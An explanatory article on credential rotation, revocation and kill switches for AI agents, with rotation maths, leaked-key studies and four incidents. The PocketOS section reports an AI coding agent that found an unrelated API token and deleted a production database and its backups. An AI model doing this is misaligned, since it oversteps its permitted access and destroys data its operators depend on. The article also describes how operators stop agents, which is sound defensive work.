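# Credential rotation and kill-switch testing for AI agents

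## What are an AI agent's credentials, and what is a kill switch?

An AI agent combines an AI model with software that lets it take actions in other systems, such as sending a message or moving money. Those systems accept a request only if it comes with a credential, which is a secret or signed token that serves as proof of who is making the request and what they may do. Credential rotation means replacing a credential with a new one and making the old one stop working. A kill switch is the mechanism and procedure an operator uses to stop an agent from taking further actions. Testing a kill switch means using it on purpose, outside an emergency, and measuring the result.

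Credential rotation and kill-switch testing both predate AI. In *Back to the Future*, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treat agents' credential problems as largely the same ones that have existed in identity management for decades.

The example used throughout is an online shop's support agent, which reads customers' email, updates the customer database and issues refunds through a payment company.

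### The model and the harness

Suppose a customer emails to say that a lamp arrived broken. The harness, the software around the model, passes the email to the model along with a list of available tools. The model returns text, which can include a request to use a tool, such as one that looks up the order. The harness attaches the database credential, sends the query and adds the result to the model's input. The model may then request a refund, which the harness sends to the payment company with a different credential. This process repeats until the model writes a reply to the customer.

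Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) show the same loop in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, but they use "agent" for the software and treat the reasoning model as a separate part. Here the term covers both the model and its "scaffolding software", as it does in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), guidance from NIST and two US security agencies, NSA and CISA.

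The model never needs to receive a credential. In the simplest set-up, the harness holds the credentials in a configuration file. A more careful operator keeps them in a separate store, and the harness fetches each one when needed. An operator can also keep them away from the agent altogether. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of research, gives the example of MiniScope, a system in which an intermediary handles the agent's requests without exposing reusable credentials to it. In IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent*, Shanti Greene of the software company AnswerRocket says he has used Infisical, an open-source tool, as a broker that grants agents access on demand without exposing the credentials to them.

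The separation is weaker in many deployments. NIST points out that people often leave keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files, notes and logs. If the support agent can read files on the machine where it runs, and one of them contains the refund key, the key can end up in the model's input.

### Kinds of credential

The support agent could use any of the credentials below. The lifetimes are typical ones, and the issuer can usually set them differently.

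| Credential | Who issues it | How long it usually lasts | Use in the support agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| API key | The outside service, often through a settings page | Until someone deletes it | Issuing refunds |
| Service-account password | The shop's own administrators | Until someone changes it | Logging in to the customer database |
| OAuth access token | The email provider's authorisation server, after a person or administrator consents | Minutes to hours | Reading the mailbox |
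| OAuth refresh token | The same server | Days to months, or until someone revokes it | Obtaining the next access token |
| Certificate | A certificate authority, which the shop may run itself | Hours to a year or more | Proving to internal systems which program is calling |
| Workload identity | The cloud platform or an identity service, after a check on the running program | Minutes to hours, with automatic renewal | Replacing the database password |

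An API key is a long random string that a program sends with each call. A service account is a password-protected account that administrators create for a program. OAuth is a standard that lets a person give software limited access without handing over a password. It uses an access token, which the harness sends with every call and which soon expires, and a refresh token, which the harness uses only to get new access tokens. A mailbox connection with a one-hour access token can last for months because the harness keeps using the refresh token to replace it.

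Certificates and workload identities overlap. A certificate is a signed file that ties a name to a cryptographic key. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) defines a workload identity as one that belongs to the software application itself and lets it authenticate without static secrets such as API keys. SPIFFE, a widely used framework for workload identities, delivers them as either certificates or signed tokens, according to *AI Identity* (2026). A workload identity is distinctive because the platform issues it to a program that is already running, so nobody has to paste a secret into a file beforehand.

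Whether a thief can use a stolen credential depends on its type. API keys and ordinary access tokens work for anyone who presents them, and engineers call such tokens bearer tokens. According to NIST, API keys also give broad access to a service, with no way to set finer limits on what an agent does there, although some payment companies do let customers restrict a key. Other credentials work only with a private key that the caller holds and never sends. An OAuth extension called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession adds this requirement to tokens, so a thief who copies such a token from a log cannot use it without the private key.

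### Expiry, rotation and revocation

A credential expires automatically at a time its issuer set in advance. To rotate a credential, a person or a scheduled program creates a new one and deactivates the old one. If the shop creates a new refund key but leaves the old one active, it has two working keys and hasn't completed the rotation. Doing both steps without interrupting the agent takes some care. Revocation makes a credential invalid before it would have expired. The shop's mailbox token might expire every hour and its refund key might change every quarter, but if the agent starts refunding the wrong customers, someone has to revoke the refund key immediately.

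A credential's lifetime matters because a stolen one works until it expires. Artis (2026), in *AI Agent Identity Is Being Solved Backwards*, imagines a hundred agents running at once. Each finishes its task in two minutes but holds a token that lasts fifteen, so every token stays valid for thirteen minutes after the work is done. He calculates that 1,000 such cycles a day produce 21,666 agent-hours of unneeded validity. That is too high if the cycles follow one another, since only 720 two-minute cycles fit into a day. The corrected figure is 15,600, which still gives a thief a lot of time to use tokens that no agent needs. Artis is promoting his own design, in which tokens last five minutes by default and an agent can renew them but never widen their scope.

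An operator needs to be able to revoke credentials even when they are short-lived. The reasons for revoking an agent's access are more varied than for staff, whose access mostly ends when they leave. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists reasons including task completion, the removal of a tool, a change of prompt or model, a leaked credential and abnormal patterns of calls. It also distinguishes suspended agents from retired ones, so that revoking an agent's access does not mean deleting its records. If the shop suspends its support agent over a suspicious refund, it will want those records immediately.

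Agents can also pass on authority. Suppose the support agent sends doubtful claims to a second agent that checks for fraud, and gives it a token to read the order history. That token is a delegated credential, which an agent obtains or passes on using authority it already holds. Revoking the support agent's own token may leave the second one working, so Artis wants operators to be able to revoke a whole chain of delegation at once. Revocation is more complicated when several departments share the fraud checker. Under VERA, a scheme that *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* covers, a shared agent keeps its access as long as at least one independent authorisation for it remains.

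### Why agents collect standing credentials

A standing credential stays valid until someone removes it. The API key and the service-account password in the table are standing credentials, and the refresh token often is in practice.

Long-lived keys and tokens have spread largely because they are convenient. NIST observes that giving them to an agent is often the fastest way to get a first version working, and a successful trial can easily become the production system with its original keys still in place. Each new service adds another credential. The support agent starts with three connections, and linking it to the parcel carrier adds a fourth.

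Artis gives a reason more specific to agents. Developers can set a conventional program's permissions in advance because its behaviour is predictable, but an agent may take a different route each time, so organisations grant broad access to cover every route. Booth and colleagues also list as an open question how to give an agent only the access it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions. But Artis overstates the problem when he concludes that nobody can limit an agent's credentials before it runs. The shop knows that its agent should not delete customers or change the payment company's bank details, even though it cannot know which orders the agent will look up tomorrow.

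Many agents use a person's credentials. The OpenID Foundation (2026), a standards body for digital identity, reports that users across industries give agents their own passwords, API keys, tokens and session cookies (which keep a browser logged in). If the support agent uses the mailbox of an employee called Maria, the logs record everything it does under Maria's name, and an investigator cannot tell its actions from hers. In SC Media's *An identity security crisis looms in the age of agentic AI*, a commentator recalls an earlier wave of office automation in which groups of software robots all ran on one employee's credentials.

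A credential also needs someone to look after it once it exists. *AI Identity* reports that a specialist industry group has called for a registry that records an owner for every identity issued to software, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends naming an owner before issuing any credential. This advice suggests that many agents have no owner, though it does not measure how many. An agent can also keep running after the person who authorised it has logged out or moved to another job, and by default its refund key keeps working too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks organisations to decide in advance whether the agent's credentials should then expire, pass to someone else or need fresh approval.

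### Where a kill switch can act

An operator can interrupt the support agent's loop in five places:

- At the model service, by refusing the agent's requests for further model output.
- At the harness, by ending the program that runs the loop and preventing a restart.
- At the tool gateway, a checkpoint that all tool calls pass through, by blocking the agent's calls.
- At the credentials, by revoking them so that the mailbox, the database and the payment company reject the agent's calls.
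- At the network, by cutting the agent's machine off from other systems.

OpenAI's *Control Room*, announced in November 2026 for the company's research infrastructure, stops jobs at the model service. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Every research job sends an identifier with each request for model output, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission. Once someone terminates the job, Control Room denies it permission. The stop takes up to 35 seconds because the system caches earlier answers to handle the volume of requests. If Control Room itself goes down, every request fails. OpenAI put the check in the model service rather than in each job's code because research code is scattered and changes often. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that a terminated job's own program may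 keep running without access to the model. OpenAI has published no independent measurements of the 35 seconds.

If the shop rents its model from another company, it cannot build a Control Room. But it can revoke the API key its harness uses to call the model, which has much the same effect on the agent.

Commercial products stop agents at several of these places. The security firm CrowdStrike says in TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* that its product stops an agent at the gateway, and that a stop on the agent's own machine will follow "soon". The product also blocks the agent from relaunching and bars it from the company network.

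### Stopping an agent by revoking its credentials

Revocation has a practical advantage over the other stops because it takes effect at the systems the agent acts on. The shop does not have to find the machine where the harness is running, or know whether somebody has started a second copy. According to Clubic's *Que faire si l'IA part en vrille ?*, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA advise teams to disable the passwords and keys that an agent may have used, which can include credentials its operator did not mean it to have.

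In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of the security company Mitiga objects that the same guidance omits tokens and other identity records from the layers it tells operators to monitor. He sells security services, but the gap he identifies matters in practice, because an operator who does not know which credentials an agent has used will not know which to revoke.

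Revoking a credential cuts off everything that uses it. In IT Brew, Greene advises giving each agent its own key so that a runaway bill can be traced to the agent responsible. Separate keys also let an operator cut off one agent alone. Help Net Security's *JetStream Security enables on-demand shutdown of compromised AI agents* (2026) describes a product from another vendor, JetStream Security, that is based on separate access for each agent. The company claims that everything else keeps running when a customer stops one of them.

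Suppose instead that the support agent shares its refund key with the shop's returns page and the finance team's monthly reports. The agent begins to refund orders that nobody has complained about. If the shop revokes the key, the agent can issue no more refunds, but the returns page and the reports break. If the shop waits until its engineers have found every program that uses the key, the agent keeps paying out. Saul (2026), who runs the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advises organisations to work out before an incident what they can isolate without breaking production. For this shop, that depends on how fast it can replace a key. If it can issue a new key and install it in the returns page and the reports within minutes, it can revoke the old one almost at once. The procedure is then an ordinary rotation, except that the agent does not receive the new key.

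## Why should credentials be rotated on a schedule?

Under scheduled rotation, the shop replaces its refund key every month or quarter, even when there is no emergency. Each replacement takes work and may break the returns page. The usual justification is that a thief may already have the key without the shop knowing. Scheduled rotation ends the thief's access by a known date, even if nobody notices the theft. The benefit depends mainly on how long the theft would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

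### The exposure window

The exposure window is the time during which a thief can use a stolen credential. Suppose the shop replaces its refund key every T days and a thief copies the key at a random moment. The key's remaining life is then equally likely to be anything from zero to T days, and averages T/2 days.

Now suppose the shop would notice the theft by other means after D days, perhaps when the finance team checks the refunds, and would revoke the key at once. If D is smaller than T, the outcome depends on when the theft happens:

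- With probability D/T, the theft falls in the last D days before a replacement. The replacement then comes before anyone notices, and the window lasts between zero and D days, or D/2 on average.
- With probability 1 − D/T, the theft happens earlier than that. The shop notices before the replacement is due, and the window lasts D days.

Weighting each window by its probability gives the mean:

(D/T) × (D/2) + (1 − D/T) × D = D − D²/(2T)

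If D is equal to T or longer, the replacement always comes first and the mean window is T/2.

If the shop rotates credentials every 90 days and would notice a theft after 14 days, the mean window is 14 − 196/180, or about 12.9 days, so rotation saves roughly one day. If the theft would go unnoticed for a year, rotation cuts the mean window from 365 days to 45. The table gives the mean window for other combinations of schedule and detection time.

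| Replacement interval | Theft noticed after 14 days | Theft noticed after 30 days | Theft noticed after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 14 days | 30 days | 365 days |
| 365 days | 13.7 days | 28.8 days | 182.5 days |
| 90 days | 12.9 days | 25 days | 45 days |
| 30 days | 10.7 days | 15 days | 15 days |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 3.5 days | 3.5 days |
| One hour | Half an hour | Half an hour | Half an hour |

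When the time to notice a theft (D) is shorter than the rotation interval (T), rotation shortens the average time a thief can use the credential by a fraction D/(2T). For a theft noticed after 14 days on a 90-day schedule, that is 8%. An organization in that position gains more from better monitoring than from rotating more often. Rotating every 45 days would bring the average down to 11.8 days, while noticing thefts after 7 days instead of 14 would bring it down to 6.7.

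Detection times vary within an organization, though. Suppose it notices nine thefts in ten after 14 days and the tenth only after a year. Without rotation, a stolen credential stays usable for about 49 days on average. With a 90-day schedule, the average falls to about 16 days. Of the 33 days saved, 32 come from the one theft in ten that took a year to notice. Quarterly rotation is therefore mainly useful as protection against failures of detection.

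The formula also assumes that thefts happen at random moments, which is often too optimistic. Keys tend to leak when somebody handles them, for instance by pasting a new one into a file that turns out to be public. A thief who steals a credential as soon as it is issued has up to 90 days to use a 90-day key, or an hour to use a one-hour token.

### How long leaks go unnoticed

Measurements of leaked keys suggest that a year of exposure is a realistic estimate. Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Keys on Doormats*, searched about 10 million websites for working credentials to 14 services and found 1,748, including 181 for OpenAI. They then looked for the same keys in stored copies of the pages going back up to five years. The keys had been public for 12 months on average, and only about 10% disappeared in the first month.

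The 12-month average may overstate how long a typical leak lasts, because a search on one date catches long exposures more often than short ones and misses every key that its owner had already revoked. But the exposures in the sample had not yet ended when the researchers found them, so they lasted longer than the researchers measured.

In August 2026, Truffle Security re-tested 10,616 Amazon Web Services (AWS) keys that had appeared in public over the previous four years, and 88% still worked (*768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights*, 2026). Among the 2,903 working keys whose creation date it could see, the median age was five years. The company published the research to launch a product for analysing leaked keys, but it describes its method in detail.

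Only 398 of those 2,903 keys had a newer key alongside them. These look like unfinished rotations, where somebody created a new key but left the old one active. Truffle Security presents the figure as a measure of how rarely owners rotate, but the sample can't be used to measure that because it includes only working keys, which excludes leaked keys whose owners completed a rotation.

Deactivating the old key during rotation also disables every copy of it, a benefit the formula leaves out. Copies survive in backups, logs and shared code, and the owner often cannot find or delete them all. Truffle Security saw 43% of the keys in its wider collection more than once. Its largest source was public datasets on Hugging Face, many of them copies of public code repackaged for training AI models.

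### How quickly thieves use a leaked key

Rotation limits how long a thief can use a key, but misuse can begin long before any scheduled replacement. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes decoy web servers that gave fake AWS credentials to anyone who requested the right file. Over six days in August and September 2026, an automated script took more than fifty sets. In two of the thefts, the first attempt to call an AI model with the stolen credentials came ten seconds after the decoy issued them. AWS refused every call because the credentials had no permissions.

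The script also requested the settings files of AI coding tools such as Cursor and Aider, so its targets included agents' keys. As hrbrmstr points out, rotating keys every night would still leave this thief with a working key for most of a day.

Other tests found longer delays that depended on where the key leaked. In an experiment covered by Help Net Security's *The shocking speed of AWS key exploitation* (2024), researchers left AWS keys in public places and waited:

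- On the code-sharing site GitHub and on DockerHub, which hosts packaged software, attackers used the keys within minutes.
- On PyPI, Pastebin and the Postman Community, it took several hours.
- On GitLab, Stack Overflow, Reddit and several other sites, it took one to five days.
- Nobody used the keys left on npm or in private GitHub Gists.

These are times to first use, and the first user is not always a criminal. When a contributor to the SANS Internet Storm Center posted decoy AWS keys on GitHub, alerts arrived within minutes, but almost all the attempts to use the keys came from a single company. All these experiments also put keys where strangers could find them, so they provide little evidence of how soon a key stolen from an employee's laptop would be used. Such a key might sit unused for months before somebody sells it.

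Rotation helps most when the harm from a stolen credential grows over time. Someone with stolen access to the shop's mailbox could read new customer emails every day until the access ended. A thief with the shop's refund key could send money to their own cards within the first hour, and a 90-day schedule would not prevent that. For the refund key, a daily limit on refunds would protect the shop better than a shorter schedule.

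### NIST's rule against forced password changes

The authentication volume of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) says that online services "SHALL NOT require subscribers to change passwords periodically", though they must force a change when there is evidence of compromise. The previous edition only advised against periodic changes. Anyone who proposes scheduled rotation is therefore likely to hear that NIST has abandoned the idea.

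NIST's reasons are about how people handle passwords. In an appendix that mainly defends the current edition's rules on length and complexity, NIST explains that people struggle to memorise arbitrary secrets and so choose ones that are easy to guess. They also respond to rules predictably, for example by turning "password" into "Password1!", and they may write a difficult password down somewhere unsafe.

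NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines Frequently Asked Questions*, written for the previous edition of the guidelines, says that people choose weaker passwords when they expect to change them soon, and that the replacement is often the old password with a number increased. An attacker who knows the old password can then guess the new one. Paul Grassi, who co-wrote the guidelines, said the research showed that expiry rules did little for security and harmed the user's experience (Strom, 2017).

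Most of this does not apply to the refund key. The payment company generates it at random, nobody memorises it, and knowing the old key does not help anyone guess the new one. The guidelines also do not claim to cover such keys, as NIST writes in the main volume that they do not explicitly address machine-to-machine authentication or access to APIs on a person's behalf. Ryan Galluzzo, who co-wrote the guidelines, expects software agents to need a new set of controls, according to GovCIO Media's *NIST Releases Overhauled Digital Identity Guidelines to Combat Modern Threats*.

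Some of NIST's reasons for banning periodic password changes also apply to agent credentials. If an administrator invents the service-account password and changes it from "Autumn2026" to "Winter2026", the new password is as weak as NIST would predict. If an engineer has to paste in a new refund key by hand every month, they may keep it in a note or leave the old key active in case something breaks. NIST's point about workarounds is a good reason to automate rotation and let software generate the secrets. If the agent logs in with Maria's own password, the ban itself applies, and a better remedy than rotation is to give the agent its own credential.

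NIST's advice on cryptographic keys, by contrast, supports scheduled replacement. In *Recommendation for Key Management*, a draft revision of NIST's guidance, Barker and Barker (2025) suggest replacing a private key used for authentication after no more than one or two years. They base their intervals more on how well organisations control access to keys than on the strength of the cryptography. They prefer one year to two mainly because unauthorised access to a key is more likely over two years than over one.

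The same reasoning applies to API keys, probably more strongly. A private key can stay on one machine, but the harness sends an API key with every call, so the API key can leak in more places. However, Barker and Barker describe their figures, which are in years, as rough, order-of-magnitude guidelines. The figures support replacing machine secrets periodically, but they don't support a 90-day interval in particular.

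### What rotation does not stop

The half-hour figure for a one-hour token holds only if the thief cannot renew the token. A stolen access token for the mailbox stops working within the hour, but a thief who also has the refresh token may be able to keep getting new access tokens until the shop revokes the refresh token or it expires.

The same problem arises when the thief can get into wherever the harness stores its keys. If they can read the configuration file today, they can read it again after the next rotation. The exposure window then lasts until somebody cuts off that access, regardless of the rotation schedule.

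A thief may also use a stolen key to obtain others. *How an Exposed AWS Access Key Can Lead to Full Account Takeover* (Rudgers, 2026) describes attackers who found AWS keys in a public storage area and gained full administrative control of the account in under ten minutes. An administrator can create new credentials, which remain in place after the original key is replaced.

A key does not always stop working as soon as its owner deletes it. Researchers at the security company Aikido found that deleted Google API keys could remain usable for up to 23 minutes (Johnson, 2026, *Threat hunters find Google API keys still usable 23 minutes after deletion*). This delay hardly matters for rotation on a 90-day schedule, but it matters a great deal when a thief is already using the key or an operator is relying on deletion to stop an agent.

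Rotation also doesn't stop an agent from misusing its own access. If the support agent starts refunding customers who never complained, the next scheduled rotation gives the harness a new refund key and the refunds continue. *What breaks when secrets rotation is the only control for AI agents?*, from the machine-identity industry group NHIMG, adds that an agent can obtain another credential through a different connection while the operator is replacing the first. NHIMG recommends treating rotation as a way to contain damage and checking each action when the agent requests it.

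Properly deactivating an old key disables every copy of it, so NHIMG is less convincing when it warns that a rotated credential may remain reachable through another copy. Duplicate copies are still a problem because deactivating the key may break a program that nobody remembered was using it.

### Benefits that do not depend on the interval

Besides shortening the exposure window, rotation can cut off forgotten agents. Suppose the shop tried out a second agent last year to answer questions about deliveries, and the employee who built it has since left. Its database password still works because nobody has had a reason to change it. If the shop replaces every credential each quarter and gives new ones only to agents whose owners ask for them, the delivery agent loses access at the next rotation.

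This seems to be common. Among the accounts whose bills Truffle Security could see, median spending in July 2026 was three cents, and the company concludes that the typical leaked key belongs to an abandoned experiment. Such a key costs its owner so little that the bill gives them no reason to look at it.

Full automation can remove this benefit. A program that renews every credential on schedule will keep giving the delivery agent working passwords for as long as both are running. The shop can avoid this by automating the replacement but asking a named owner to confirm, perhaps twice a year, that the agent still needs access.

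Rotation also shows who owns a credential and what depends on it. Before replacing the refund key, the shop has to find out which programs use it, and any program it misses will fail. The returns page would break within minutes, but the finance team's report might not fail until the end of the month, so the shop should not assume after one day without failures that it has found everything. It is still much better to learn about the report during a planned change than while an agent is paying out refunds.

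Scheduled rotation also gives an organisation practice for emergencies. An emergency replacement involves the same steps as a scheduled one, so an organisation that goes through them every quarter knows who has permission to carry them out and how long they take.

Demir and colleagues found that owners were slow to revoke exposed keys after a warning. After the researchers emailed the websites concerned, the number of keys exposed on the pages fell by half within two weeks. The number of working keys fell by only 26%, from 1,175 to 865, and 660 still worked after 172 days. Many owners had removed the key from the page without revoking it, so anyone who had already copied it could still use it. The researchers suggest that some owners thought removal was enough, that some keys were harmless or no longer in use, and that others served several purposes and would have been disruptive to revoke.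 They did not test whether organisations that rotate keys regularly responded faster, so the idea that practice helps remains an inference. But a 90-day rotation schedule, properly carried out, would have deactivated all 660 keys even if nobody had read the email.

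## What has happened when credentials were left in place?

Counts of leaked keys show only how often owners leave credentials working. Four incidents from 2023 to 2026 show what happens when somebody uses such a credential. In three, thieves used stolen credentials, and in the fourth, an AI agent used a token it had found in a file. How much a rotation schedule would have helped depends mostly on how long the thieves waited before using the credentials and whether they could have stolen the replacements too.

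| Incident | Credential | Why it still worked | Length of misuse | Would rotation every 90 days have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Exchange Online, 2023 | Signing key from 2016 | Microsoft had stopped rotating its consumer keys | About six weeks | Probably |
| Cloudflare, 2023 | One service token and three service accounts | Staff thought nothing used them | Ten days | Possibly |
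| Salesloft Drift, 2025 | Customers' OAuth tokens | Neither Salesloft nor its customers had noticed the theft | Ten days | Probably not |
| PocketOS, 2026 | API token for a hosting service | It was in a file that an AI agent could read | Nine seconds | No |

### Microsoft's 2016 signing key

A signing key is more powerful than an API key or an access token. When someone logs in to their email, Microsoft's identity system issues a token and signs it with a private key. The mail service checks the signature and opens the mailbox of the user named in the token. Anyone who has the signing key can therefore make working tokens for other people's mailboxes without their passwords.

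According to the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board, Microsoft created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts and planned to retire it in March 2021. In May 2023, more than two years after that date, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, which investigators link to China, was using the key to forge tokens for Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service.

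Microsoft had automated key rotation in its identity system for businesses. It meant to do the same in the older consumer system, where staff still replaced keys by hand, and rarely. After a major cloud outage in 2021 was linked to this manual process, Microsoft stopped rotating consumer keys altogether. It had no automatic alert to tell the responsible teams how old the active keys were. Microsoft told the Board that unexpected difficulties in hardening the consumer key systems had delayed the removal of the 2016 key.

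Even a valid consumer key should not have given access to business mailboxes. Microsoft had published its consumer and business signing keys in one list because customers wanted a single place for their software to look them up. It did not adequately update the code libraries that checked tokens against this list, and some applications, including email, accepted a signature from either kind of key. A thief with one old consumer key could therefore get into almost any Exchange Online account.

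The forged tokens worked for about six weeks, starting no later than 15 May 2023. The Board says the access ended on 24 June, when Microsoft invalidated the key, but it also says that Microsoft identified the key's role only on about 26 June. Storm-0558 got into mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The victims included the US Commerce Secretary and the US ambassador to China.

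The State Department, not Microsoft, detected the misuse, because it had paid for extra logging and written its own alert for unusual mailbox access. Without that alert, the misuse could have gone on much longer.

The Board concludes that the 2016 key "would not have been valid in 2023" if Microsoft had kept up manual rotation, finished automating it and set up alerts for ageing keys. Rotation might still not have protected the mailboxes, because nobody knows when or how Storm-0558 obtained the key. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses and was still investigating them nine months later.

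Microsoft mainly suspects that the theft is connected to a break-in on its corporate network between April and August 2021, though it has no direct evidence of a link. If the two are connected, the thieves had the key for at least 20 months before the email thefts came to light, and even yearly rotation would have made it useless by then. But they may instead have taken the key in early 2023 from somewhere they could still reach, in which case they could have taken whichever key was current. The Board recommends frequent automated rotation, for example monthly, and storing keys in isolated systems. Isolated storage matters most if the thieves could come back for another key.

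### Four credentials that Cloudflare missed

Cloudflare, which runs a global network that protects and speeds up websites, knew that thieves had some of its credentials. On 18 October 2023, intruders entered its systems with a token taken from Okta, a company that manages staff logins. In *How Cloudflare mitigated yet another Okta compromise*, Cloudflare said its security team had quickly identified the full extent of the break-in and contained it.

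Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas write in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* that Cloudflare meant to replace all of its leaked credentials, which numbered in the thousands, but did not replace four. One was a service token for Moveworks, a workplace software product. It gave remote access to the Atlassian system that held Cloudflare's internal wiki and bug reports. The other three were service accounts: one with administrative rights over the bug reports, one for the source code and one for a separate AWS environment. Staff had not replaced the four because they mistakenly believed the credentials were unused. Cloudflare does not say how old the credentials were.

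The intruders began testing the credentials on 14 November, 27 days after the Okta theft. The next day they used the Moveworks token and the administrative account to enter the wiki and the bug database. There they read tickets about replacing secrets and about Cloudflare's response to the Okta breach. On 16 November they created a new account that looked like an ordinary employee's, so they could still get in if Cloudflare removed the one they were using. They later installed remote-control software on the server and downloaded 76 source code repositories to it. Cloudflare could not confirm that the code had left the server but assumed it had.

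On 23 November the intruders added the service account to an administrator group, which set off an automated alert. Cloudflare deactivated the account 35 minutes after the alert and found the fake employee account 48 minutes after that. The intruders' last known activity came the next morning, 18 hours after the service account was deactivated. By then they no longer needed the stolen credential, because they had their own software on the server.

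Prince and colleagues say that the intruders reached no customer data and had very little effect on operations. Cloudflare still replaced more than 5,000 production credentials, examined 4,893 systems and reinstalled the software on every machine in its global network. It sent equipment from an unopened data centre in Brazil back to the manufacturers, who found nothing wrong, but Cloudflare replaced it anyway. A large part of the technical staff worked on this effort, which Cloudflare called "Code Red", from 27 November to 5 January. The company gives no figure for the cost.

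A rotation schedule might have made up for the failed clean-up. If the theft fell at a random point in the rotation cycle, a 90-day schedule would have had a 30% chance (27 days out of 90) of replacing the credentials before the intruders first tried them, and a 30-day schedule would have had a 90% chance. Both figures assume that the schedule would have covered these four credentials, but a schedule based on the same mistaken list of what was in use could have skipped them too.

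### Tokens that Salesloft held for its customers

Drift is an AI agent that chats with visitors to companies' websites. Many customers connected it to their accounts at Salesforce, a service that stores sales and support records, and Drift used OAuth tokens to access those accounts. Salesloft, which runs Drift, kept the tokens in its own cloud environment. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) points out that a break-in at Salesloft therefore also exposed its customers' Salesforce accounts, although most customers probably saw Drift as just another approved app.

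Salesloft, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, said that intruders had access to its GitHub account between March and June 2025. They then got into Drift's AWS environment and took customers' tokens. CyberScoop reported that Salesloft had still not explained how the intruders got into the GitHub account.

The thieves used the tokens against Salesforce accounts from 8 August to at least 18 August, according to Google's report on the attack, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The thieves had refresh tokens as well as access tokens, so the short life of an access token would have given little protection.

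Cloudflare was also a victim of this attack, and the whole intrusion took less than five days. According to Cloudflare (2025), the thieves first logged in to its Salesforce account late on 12 August and looked around over the next two days. On 17 August they copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide what they had done.

A 90-day schedule could have interrupted an attack of this length, but only by luck. The chance of a scheduled replacement falling within any given ten days is one in nine. If all 700 organisations had replaced their tokens every 90 days on unrelated dates, about 78 would have done so during the attack, some of them after their data had been stolen. For Cloudflare, where the intruders were active for about four and a half days, the chance would have been 5%.

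Scheduled rotation is more likely to have helped if the thieves held the tokens for a while before using them. If they copied the tokens at the end of June, 39 days before the attack began, a customer on a 90-day schedule would have had a 43% chance of replacing its token before the attack. But neither Google nor Cloudflare says when the thieves copied the tokens, and the replacement token would have gone into the same Salesloft environment as the old one, where the thieves might still have been able to reach it.

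After the attack, Cloudflare began weekly replacement of the secrets for services connected to Salesforce. If the thieves had copied its token by 8 August and could not get another, weekly replacement would have disabled the stolen token by 15 August, two days before the bulk export. Weekly replacement might not have stopped the smaller theft of support-case data on 13 August.

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August, which ended the thieves' access to Salesforce accounts but did not disable the credentials they had found in the stolen data. Larsen and colleagues believe that stealing such credentials was the main purpose of the attack. The thieves searched the exported records for passwords, AWS keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. People paste these into support requests.

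Customers needed to know about the theft before they could replace those credentials. In its first warning, on 20 August, Salesloft asked them to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but did not mention that anyone had stolen tokens (Krebs on Security, 2025). Cloudflare learned on 23 August that it was affected. It then found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text and replaced them between 26 and 29 August, at least nine days after the export. It saw no suspicious use of any of them.

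On 9 August, three days before they entered Cloudflare's Salesforce account, the thieves tested a Cloudflare API token they had obtained elsewhere, and Cloudflare's systems rejected it as invalid. They would have met more rejections like this if more of the credentials had stopped working. Cloudflare does not know where the token came from and does not say why it was invalid, so the rejection is not evidence that rotation had worked.

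### A token in a file that an agent could read

The PocketOS incident is the only one of the four in which an AI agent misused the credential. The details warrant some caution because most come from the company's founder, Jer Crane, and the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* describes the events as "reportedly" true.

PocketOS makes software for car-rental companies and kept its database with a hosting company called Railway. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, on 24 April 2026 PocketOS was using Cursor, an AI coding tool, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a private copy of the system for testing changes, when it hit a credential mismatch. It searched unrelated files and found a Railway API token. PocketOS had reportedly created the token only to add and remove web domains,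 but Railway accepted it for far more than that.

The agent used the token to delete a storage volume that held the live database. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups. According to a press report archived by the AI Incident Database, the disruption to PocketOS and its customers lasted 30 hours.

Rotation would not have prevented this. If PocketOS had replaced the token the day before and saved the new one in the same file, the agent would still have found a working token.

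A token that could only manage domains would have prevented the deletion, and so would keeping the token somewhere the agent could not read. An expiry date could also have helped. PocketOS presumably changed its domains only occasionally, so it could have created a token for each change and set it to expire after an hour. The file would then have held an expired token on most days.

### Why the credentials still worked

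Microsoft abandoned rotation because it had contributed to an outage. A pause after a major outage is reasonable, since the next attempt might cause another. But Microsoft had no automated replacement and no alert for old keys, so the pause could go on for years without anyone having to justify it. An organisation that pauses rotation should set a date to restart it and name someone who must approve any extension. It should also keep measuring the age of its keys during the pause, since checking their age carries no risk of an outage.

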